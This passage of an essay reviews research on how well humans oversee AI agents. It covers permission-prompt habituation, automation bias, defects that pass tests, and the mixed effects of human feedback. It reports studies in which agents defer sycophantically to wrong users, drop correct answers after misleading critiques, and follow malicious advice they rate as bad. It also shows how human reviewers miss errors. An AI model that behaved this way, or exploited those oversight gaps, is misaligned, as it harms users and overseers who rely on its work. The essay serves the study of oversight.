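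But plans also give people more to disagree about. Few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder, but there may be several sound ways to reorganise a program. A developer who rejects one may simply prefer another, or may realise on reading it that the request left something out. The 39% could therefore come from closer reading, more differences in preference, or both. It also doesn't show that people catch bad plans, since someone could reject four plans in ten over style and still approve one that deletes the wrong table. Measuring the catch rate for plans would require planting faults in them, as it did for commands.

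### Habituation

The drop from 17% to 5% over a session is what one would expect from habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that a person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it. The brain then automatically and unconsciously compares each later warning with that model. If the two look alike, the person reacts from the model and pays less attention to the warning itself. A person can therefore miss an unusual command in a permission prompt that has the usual layout. The response recovers, at least partly, after a rest.

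Vance and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory with 102 students, who installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to install an app if the list included permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps.

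At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. By the end of the three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always had the same design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

These students knew what to look for, and about 37% of the warnings they saw contained it, so neither ignorance nor rarity can explain the decline. Boredom with the task may explain some of it, but both groups had the same task, and the difference between them suggests that the warnings' repeated appearance also contributed. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, whereas a coding agent can produce dozens in an afternoon.

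An earlier experiment, described in Vance and colleagues' review, is more like the swapped command test. People clicked through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and when the content changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The match with Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, since the tasks were different, but both experiments measured whether people were still reading.

The fall in Anthropic's study could have causes other than habituation. Testers also get tired, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment for the swap, so some of the fall could come from differences between testers.

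### Defects that pass the tests

Anyone who reads the prompt can see a dangerous command in it, but mistakes in finished work are harder to find because the person first has to think of what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 Python programmers, most of them at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one that passed the check but had a silent defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

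In one task, the program had to add up gym members' bills, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the member should then owe nothing.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Most of the people who missed one had not simply accepted the code, as the paper's breakdown of the other 43 cases makes clear:

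| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its work | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures thus came from people who did some extra checking, but never of anything the task required. They would have seemed diligent to an observer who counted tests and messages. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about it.

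The participants could rarely tell that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on each task stayed between 3.8 and 4.5, although the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Because that share varied so much, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally claimed to be more thorough did not check more than those who claimed less.

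Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in time spent looking for the defect was smaller than these averages suggest.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

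Performance also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had actually done. One said afterwards that the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Such feedback may be a good way to get people to check, but users seldom get it in ordinary work, where a silent defect can go unnoticed for months.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful, but a single success is enough to make them less careful again.

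The sample is too small to settle this. Only six people were in the group with a task in between, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks, although the difference between them remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty. The size of the drop is also hard to explain. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure only raised that rate temporarily, the rate should have fallen back to around 39%, not to 9%. Either the correct task made people less careful than they were at the start, or chance produced much of the gap. The researchers call the result suggestive.

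### Automation bias and complacency

One participant in that study ran the checks and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, would call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, as when someone accepts faulty code because the tests passed. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as approving a harmful command because the agent proposed it.

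Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Those without the computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Students in a basic simulator are very different from trained crews, and even more different from people who supervise software agents. Still, the result shows that an aid that is usually right can make people perform worse at a task than they would without it.

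A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching automation that seems to work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

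When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. So they detected failures poorly only when they had other work to do, and many people hope to use agents while doing other work. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study of the web agent Magentic-UI wanted to do something else while it ran and come back to the result. One of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described the same lapse in attention: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

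The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable for the result helps them notice wrong steps. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights with automation failures and told some that they would be held accountable for aspects of their performance. Being told this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. If feeling accountable does help, Anthropic's testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, were probably less vigilant than developers who have to maintain the code.

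Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember expected signals that had never appeared. So a critic who is asked afterwards what they checked may answer honestly but inaccurately.

### Trust in a plausible process

Another reason people approve a web agent's run is that the steps look sensible. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had doubts about what the agent was doing but still didn't check. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

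The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run, writing the summaries by hand to test the designs before anyone built them. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether each of the agent's answers was correct.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation design was a short written justification, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
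- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

People caught the fewest errors with the design that most emphasised the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result. The agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy down the wrong price, and a flowchart that shows the order of the visits can hide the price.

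The ranking of the designs is less certain. Each design came with its own questions, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones, and the gaps between designs are about three judgements each. The specification also took the most time, and participants using it turned most often to the agent's full record. Some complained that it showed the answer out of context. The missing context may have helped them, if it led them to check for themselves.

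For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half the answers were wrong.

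Participants seemed to find errors faster with the new interface. They took an average of 230 seconds when they correctly rejected an answer, compared with 271 seconds on the ordinary display. The standardized effect was −0.65, where a magnitude of 0.5 counts as medium, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, meaning no effect.

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers.

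Participants did report more confidence in their wrong approvals with the new display. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 3.6 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one. Average confidence among those who accepted a right answer fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7. With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less confident when the answer they accepted was wrong, but this difference disappeared with the new display. The samples are tiny, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

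The green ticks are one possible cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants could also freely use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If so, they would probably catch fewer than 13 in 24 wrong answers outside the study.

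## Does human feedback make an agent's work better or worse?

A critic who misses half of an agent's errors can still improve its work, as long as they leave the correct steps alone. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how this works in practice with 248 paid online participants. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment, so no real money or bookings were at stake. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when the study appeared.

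The experiment had four conditions. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, and the others had to take it as written. Within each half, some participants saw every action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. For the rest, the agent acted alone.

The researchers picked three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was perfect. They scored the plans from 1 to 5 and compared the agent's actions with a correct sequence, without penalizing harmless extra steps such as an additional flight search. In the table, the first score after each arrow is for participants whose agent then acted alone, and the second is for those who also reviewed its actions.

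| Task | Plan score, before → after editing | Success: fully automatic | Reviewed actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | 2.0 → 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card repayment | 3.0 → 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Television repair | 3.0 → 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5.0 → 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
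| 5. Return flight | 5.0 → 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5.0 → 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The agent took exactly one action for each main step of a plan, and this plan put both exchanges in one step, so the agent made the first and skipped the second. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but few got both exchanges done. Those who could only review actions could not add the missing one, and none of them succeeded.

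The perfect plans got worse, partly because a plan that scores 5 can't improve. But the worse plans also led to worse results for the alarms, where success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent acted alone. Two of the three flawed plans also got slightly worse, although they had room to improve. Across all three, gains and losses almost cancelled out.

One possible reason is that people deleted steps more often (394 times) than they added them (183 times). One participant complained that the plans were "far too detailed", but the agent needed those details to fill in its actions.

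Reviewing actions made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan. The plan was right, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and a participant who noticed could choose the other one. On the other five tasks, reviewing the actions of an unedited plan never raised the success rate and lowered it slightly on four, though none of those drops is statistically reliable.

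He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. Their analysis left out tasks on which a participant's editing had lowered the plan's score. This helps isolate the effect of execution, but it also leaves out the harm the same participant did by editing the plan. Participants involved in both planning and execution succeeded 58% of the time without those tasks. With every task included, as in the table, they succeeded 56% of the time, against 54% for the fully automatic agent.

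The published results also exclude four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the agent's own six plans counted as low-quality, so all four must have made plans worse by editing them. Excluding these participants makes editing look safer than it was. Editing lowered the average plan score by about 0.18 among those who remained. With the four included, the drop would be roughly 0.20 to 0.26, depending on how bad their plans were. The bias is modest, but some people who use agents edit carelessly, and the study had also dropped anyone who failed an attention check.

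Taking part didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust, either. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and an answer counted as well calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, 50% or 51% of answers were well calibrated in every condition. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 50%, and most people seem to have done nearly that. Depending on the task and condition, 75% to 97% gave the right answer about plans that started out perfect, compared with 3% to 27% for plans that started out flawed.

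### Studies that found large gains

Three other studies reported much better results when people and agents worked together. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) had people plan trips, analyse data and write up related research with an agent. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let people pause a web agent and take over the browser. *Magentic-UI* tested its system on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions that each have one correct answer.

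| Study | Human critic | Agent's model | Agent alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 99 real people | GPT-4o | Baseline for comparison | Preferred in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research write-ups |
| *Magentic-UI* | Simulated by GPT-4o, with a written solution plan | GPT-4o | 30.3% correct | 51.9% correct |
| | Simulated by o4-mini, a stronger model | GPT-4o | 30.3% correct | 42.6% correct |
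| Huq and colleagues | Three members of the research team | GPT-4o | 48% success | 95% success |
| | The same three | Llama 3.1 8B | 4% success | 81% success |

The agents all ran on models from 2024, so their success rates are out of date, but the question of where the gains came from is still relevant.

In the first study, the judges were the participants themselves, who had relevant expertise or a practical need for the result. They compared the result they had worked on with one that an autonomous agent produced from their opening request alone. A traveller who has told the agent what she likes will prefer the trip that reflects it, and that is a real benefit. But people may also favour work they helped produce, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

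Shao and colleagues also ran a simulated version, in which GPT-4o played the user and had hidden information about the task. Collaboration raised the average quality of finished travel plans from 0.59 to 0.67 out of 1, but the pair finished only 74% of plans within the step limit, compared with 87% for the agent alone. If unfinished plans count as zero, collaboration lowers average quality from 0.52 to 0.49. By the same calculation, data analysis falls from 0.40 to 0.39 and research write-ups improve from 0.56 to 0.64. Real participants always got a finished result because they kept pressing for one.

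The accuracy gains for Magentic-UI were measured with only simulated users. The simulated user with the solution plan was told to guide the agent without revealing the answer, but it leaked the answer in 6% of tasks. In another 18%, it supplied the final answer when the agent had none, so some of the improvement comes from the simulated user doing the agent's work. *Magentic-UI* calls the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. The results could just as easily be too high, since a model that has the solution doesn't get bored or start another task. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched real people use the system, five of ten recipe lists were wrong, as were most of the aquarium answers. They had no agent-only runs of those tasks, so it isn't clear whether the people helped.

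The CowPilot study used real people, but they had helped build the system and knew how it tended to fail. The agent showed each proposed step for up to five seconds, then took it unless the person objected. With GPT-4o, people took 15% of the steps and nearly doubled the agent's success rate over 27 tasks. The agent marked whether it had succeeded, and the person could overrule it.

Huq and colleagues also had people do the tasks without an agent, and they succeeded 89% of the time. People paired with GPT-4o did six points better, a difference of about five attempts if each of the three people tried every task once. People paired with the small Llama model did eight points worse than people working alone, even though the pairing greatly improved that agent's results.

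### Against the better partner alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured all three. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged.

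Combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). The average hides two opposite results:

- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
- Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same interface. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

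Combinations also did better at creating things than at choosing between set options. The average effect was positive for creation (g = 0.19), though not reliably above zero, and negative for decisions (g = −0.27). Planning with an agent involves both creation, such as drafting an itinerary, and decisions, such as approving a payment.

Most of these systems were not agents. In over 95% of them, an AI advised a person who made the final decision, whereas a person who comments on an agent's plan is advising the agent. The results apply best to approval prompts and plan edits, where the person makes the final decision.

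Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors could remain. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one in an almost entirely different set of studies. Combinations did better where the person and the AI divided the work, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

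### How good the agent's own work is

If the meta-analyses carry over to agents, feedback should help weak agents most and become riskier as agents improve. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which let a person take over from agents working in the code editor VS Code, fits the first prediction. On one level of tasks, the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, the weaker of two models, rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, while GPT-5 gained less. Those percentages match 1 success in 15 and 10 in 15, so the sample may be very small.

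The risk that feedback will make good work worse is harder to see, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that agents often fail, so many studies contain little good work to begin with. In *UpBench* (2025), which uses jobs from a real labour market, a single round of human feedback turned 18% to 23% of the jobs that agents had failed at first into successes. Some of those jobs would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any feedback. Only failed jobs received feedback, so the results can't show how often it would have spoiled a success.

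Studies also often lack a comparison with people working alone. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents did better on office tasks than fully autonomous agents at every level of difficulty. But there are no results for the experts working alone, so the advantage could have come entirely from the experts.

### Whether the person can see the error and fix it

People overlook many errors even when they are looking for them, and some of the errors in He and colleagues' tasks were harder to see than others. A participant could catch the wrong itinerary by comparing it with the request. The credit card plan left out the step of looking up the full card number from the last five digits. The plan reads well without that step, so only someone who thinks about what the payment tool needs would notice the omission.

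Better editing tools may not lead to better plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people revised plans for several agents working together, and their plans were no better with advanced editing tools than with basic ones. The advanced tools made changes easier to express, but users still had to know what to change.

The agent also has to use a correction properly. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, two much newer models, on professional desktop work. Both did best when the user gave concrete instructions for a revision. They did worse when the user interrupted partway through and they had to repair the plan without losing track of the work already done. The same request may therefore help more as an edit to a finished draft than as an interruption.

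### What the person knows that the agent doesn't

The participants in He et al.'s study worked from the same written request as the agent. They had no tastes or circumstances of their own to add, so they could contribute only care and common sense. This probably explains much of the difference between this study's results and those of the studies with large gains, where the critic usually knew something useful.

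In a rough comparison of Magentic-UI's two simulated users, extra information improved accuracy more than a stronger model did. The user with the solution plan ran on the same model as the agent and raised accuracy by about 22 points. The other ran on a stronger model but had no extra information, and it raised accuracy by about 12 points. However, few real users have a solution plan.

Later tests also found that agents did better with human help. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on hard workplace tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.83 when researchers wrote hints for it. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 passed 13.3% of research tasks without human involvement and 66.7% when it could interact with a user. Hints from someone who knows the solution show roughly how much good feedback could achieve, but an ordinary user may not know where the agent is going wrong and can expect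 a smaller improvement.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) directly varied how much the person could contribute. An agent and a person each moved a figure through a maze, and the pair succeeded as soon as either reached the target. In some layouts, the person had the better route. Agents that did well alone involved the person selectively, depending on the route. An agent that consults people less often may therefore be dividing the work sensibly, since asking someone who has nothing to add wastes a turn.

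### Who decides what counts as success

When a task has a fixed answer, any edit that departs from it counts as a mistake, even if the edit is reasonable. In He and colleagues' study, the flight request came from someone who had an important meeting next Wednesday but wanted to fly out tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. A real traveller might well have spotted a slip and changed the date, but a participant who did so would have made the plan worse by the study's scoring. Sensible changes like this could account for some of the harm from editing, but they can't explain why so few people fixed the currency plan.

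When users judge the result themselves, their preferences count fully, but so do their feelings about the process. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared a spreadsheet agent with and without a stage for discussing the plan. Participants preferred the version with planning, even though the final spreadsheets were similar. Most answered the agent's questions and then left its plan unchanged, so the agent may have determined most of the choices by which questions it asked.

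In their follow-up to CowPilot, Huq, Bigham and colleagues had the same agent ask for input only when a model predicted that the user would want to step in. Users rated this version an average of 36.8% higher than the earlier one. That is an improvement for users, but the ratings don't show whether the agent completed more tasks.

A fairer test would have users write down what they want before they start, then have someone else check both results against that list without knowing which one had human feedback. It would still miss anything users realize they want only after the work has begun.

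## What happens when an agent follows a mistaken correction?

Suppose a passenger asks an agent to get her to a workshop in Lisbon. The agent finds the date, a Thursday, in her invitation and plans a flight for Wednesday. She skims the plan, misremembers the date, and writes that the workshop is on Friday, so she wants to fly on Thursday. This is a judgement error, because she would withdraw the correction if she reread the invitation. An agent that takes her at her word might continue like this:

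| Round | What the agent does | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds her correction to the history | One message from her |
| 2 | Rewrites the plan around Friday | Another rewrite |
| 3 | Buys a non-refundable ticket for Thursday | The price of a second ticket |
| 4 | Books a hotel from Thursday night | A cancellation fee |
| 5 | Tells the organisers she will arrive on Thursday evening | An apology, and perhaps her place at the workshop |

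The costs add up, so by round 5 she faces everything in the last column. Yet there was only one mistake, and every later step would be correct if the workshop were on Friday. Someone who checked only the hotel booking would approve it because it matches the flight.

The invitation is still in the history, so the agent has two dates and could ask her which is right. But each step it bases on Friday adds another item that matches Friday. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a similar effect in conversations, where a model's earlier wrong answers make its final answer less accurate.

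A wrong correction can also affect later runs if the agent saves it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents failed 43.4% of the time on one group of later tasks when they had saved a user's wrong claim, compared with 17.8% when the claim had stayed in the first chat. The passenger may therefore have to correct the agent's notes as well as her bookings.

### Yielding to mistaken users

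Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In a chat, this leads to a bad answer, but an agent that wrongly accepts blame may try to fix a file that was working. Most tests of sycophancy examine only the reply. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) also scores the harm the agent's next actions do to the workspace, and finds that agents damage correct work when users falsely accuse them of a mistake. *XYEval* (2026), which adapts existing agent benchmarks to test how agents handle users' communication failures, also finds that agents go along with bad advice.

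Agents may follow bad advice even when they can detect that it is bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on six recent models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best deal while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead, and it sent the agents advice at every step.

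Without advice, the agents succeeded on 67% to 74% of tasks. Good advice raised success by an average of 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. When the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, all six gave malicious advice a negative average rating and good advice a positive one. So the agents could often recognise malicious advice when asked to rate it, but didn't reliably use that judgement when they acted.

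The adviser was trying to deceive the agents, so it was a worse influence than most mistaken users would be. But the agents knew its messages were suggestions from an outside adviser, and they might defer more to the person they work for. With only 24 tasks, four of them on websites, the results for individual models are rough.

Repeated review may make agents yield more. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more sycophancy in agents than in single exchanges, and attributes the increase to agents' feedback loops and reconsideration checkpoints. The increase was sometimes larger in more capable models. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (2025), strong agents often gave up a correct answer after even a single misleading critique, written by a model and citing evidence from the web.

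### Experiments with wrong input

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents do when a language model alters one input to a task at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. Each change removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or replaced something true with something false. Every task remained solvable, though sometimes only if the agent asked the user for what was missing.

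All ten models did worse. Their average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional work such as law and investment banking, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks that involved several software applications. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 6% of its score, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about 47%. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend could be due to chance.

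Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never noted that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and in none of the 30 did it flag the input itself as possibly wrong. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work, much as the Lisbon agent did with Friday.

This is good evidence of how one model fails, but it doesn't show that all ten rarely question their inputs. The researchers read only failed runs, so they would have missed any in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered. Each task also got only one attempt per version, so some of the 30 runs may have failed by chance.

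The size of a change did not reliably predict how much harm it did. For another model, Hunyuan-3, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by only about 5. Each figure comes from about 20 cases. A likely reason is that calling a missing tool produces an error message, whereas a tool with a false description still works, so the agent gets no warning. The agent also gets no warning when a user gives it a wrong date.

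Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, compared how noise from users and noise from tools affected 24 models. Their simulated users were vague, contradicted themselves, added irrelevant details, changed the subject or tested the limits of what the agent knew. Their tools failed, returned partial results or gave false information. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 in the original version, 0.72 with noisy users and 0.61 with noisy tools. Tool noise lowered every model's score on that benchmark more than user noise did, but the average drops were nearly equal on another benchmark, VitaBench.

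It would be a mistake to conclude that agents cope well with wrong human feedback. A user who rambles or contradicts herself is different from one who confidently gives the wrong date. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difference may come from the simulated user, which is hard to control. And they tuned the noise to cause as much trouble as possible for a strong model without making the tasks impossible, so the scores describe difficult conditions, not an average day. (Training on noisy input can help, as Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Act under Noise*.)

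A drop in score doesn't show whether an agent would have done better with no feedback at all. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that answered questions by searching a Wikipedia-like collection. They changed only what the search tool returned. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely an answer's wording matches the right answer.

| What the search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
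|---|---|---|
| The right evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| Nothing | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Wrong pages every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Wrong but plausible pages every time | 9.5 | not reported |
| A wrong page first, then the right evidence | 39.1 | not reported |

GPT-4o did much worse with persistently wrong evidence than with none. It answered about half the questions from its training alone, but almost none when every search returned misleading evidence. Part of this drop may come from wasted steps rather than from accepting the false evidence, because GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps when every search was misleading.

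The last row is more encouraging. A single wrong page lowered Qwen's score by only about 6 points when later searches returned good evidence, though an agent that has accepted a mistaken correction may not look for evidence against it. A separate test altered only the first search result and counted runs as successes or failures. GPT-4o was much less affected than Qwen, for which that one result caused a large share of the total damage. In the Qwen runs, more hedging in the first step was associated with failure.

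None of these three experiments tested live human feedback. Xu and colleagues used edits written by a model, Wang and colleagues used simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues altered only the results of tools. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also report critical failures in *Beyond Blind Following*, which used noisy or incomplete instructions extracted from demonstrations of web tasks. But following an instruction written in advance is different from responding to a person who objects partway through.

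### Two reasonable critics, two results

An agent's results can vary even when nobody makes a mistake. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's ticket prices changed, and an obedient agent would have saved each of them a different amount.

Suppose an agent always does exactly what its reviewer asks. On a quarter of its tasks, two reviewers, Dev and Ella, reasonably want different results, and each run goes to one of them at random. If a benchmark counts only Dev's result as correct, then:

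- success on one attempt = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%
- success on eight attempts in a row (pass^8) = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 75.1%

If Dev reviewed every run and never changed his mind, both figures would be 100%. The agent looks unreliable under the rota because the benchmark counts Ella's preferences as errors. But whichever reviewer is right, the inconsistency is still a problem for a company that wants the same request to produce the same result.

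Agents also vary in this way without a second reviewer, because they can interpret an unclear request differently each time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5-based agent ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

The researchers then rewrote the requests to make the criteria for success explicit. In a separate test with three runs per task, this raised the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wording of the original requests therefore caused part of the inconsistency. However, the researchers based the new wording on the benchmark's scoring program, so the agents were given the interpretation that would be scored as correct, whereas a real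 user may not have decided on one.

Feedback during the task helped too. After a failed attempt, a simulated user either let the agent try again without comment or explained what the agent had misunderstood, with up to five retries. For GPT-5, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded was 56% with plain retries and 63% with explanations. For Kimi 2.5, the figures were 50% and 63%. But unlike a human critic, who doesn't know in advance which runs need help, this simulated user saw the scoring signals and commented only on failures, so its feedback could rescue bad runs without any risk of spoiling good ones.

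### Recovery and disruption

A recovery is an intervention that rescues a run that would have failed. A disruption spoils a run that would have succeeded. Whether a critic helps overall depends on how often each happens:

change in success = (failure rate × share of failing runs flagged × recovery rate) − (success rate × share of good runs flagged × disruption rate)

Here the recovery and disruption rates apply only to runs that the critic flags. Suppose a critic flags 70% of failing runs and 20% of good ones. The agent then recovers 40% of the flagged failing runs and spoils 30% of the flagged good ones. The critic's feedback therefore rescues 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all failing runs and spoils 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all good ones.

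| Success without the critic | Rescued per 1,000 runs | Spoiled per 1,000 runs | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 112 | 36 | +7.6 points |
| 80% | 56 | 48 | +0.8 points |
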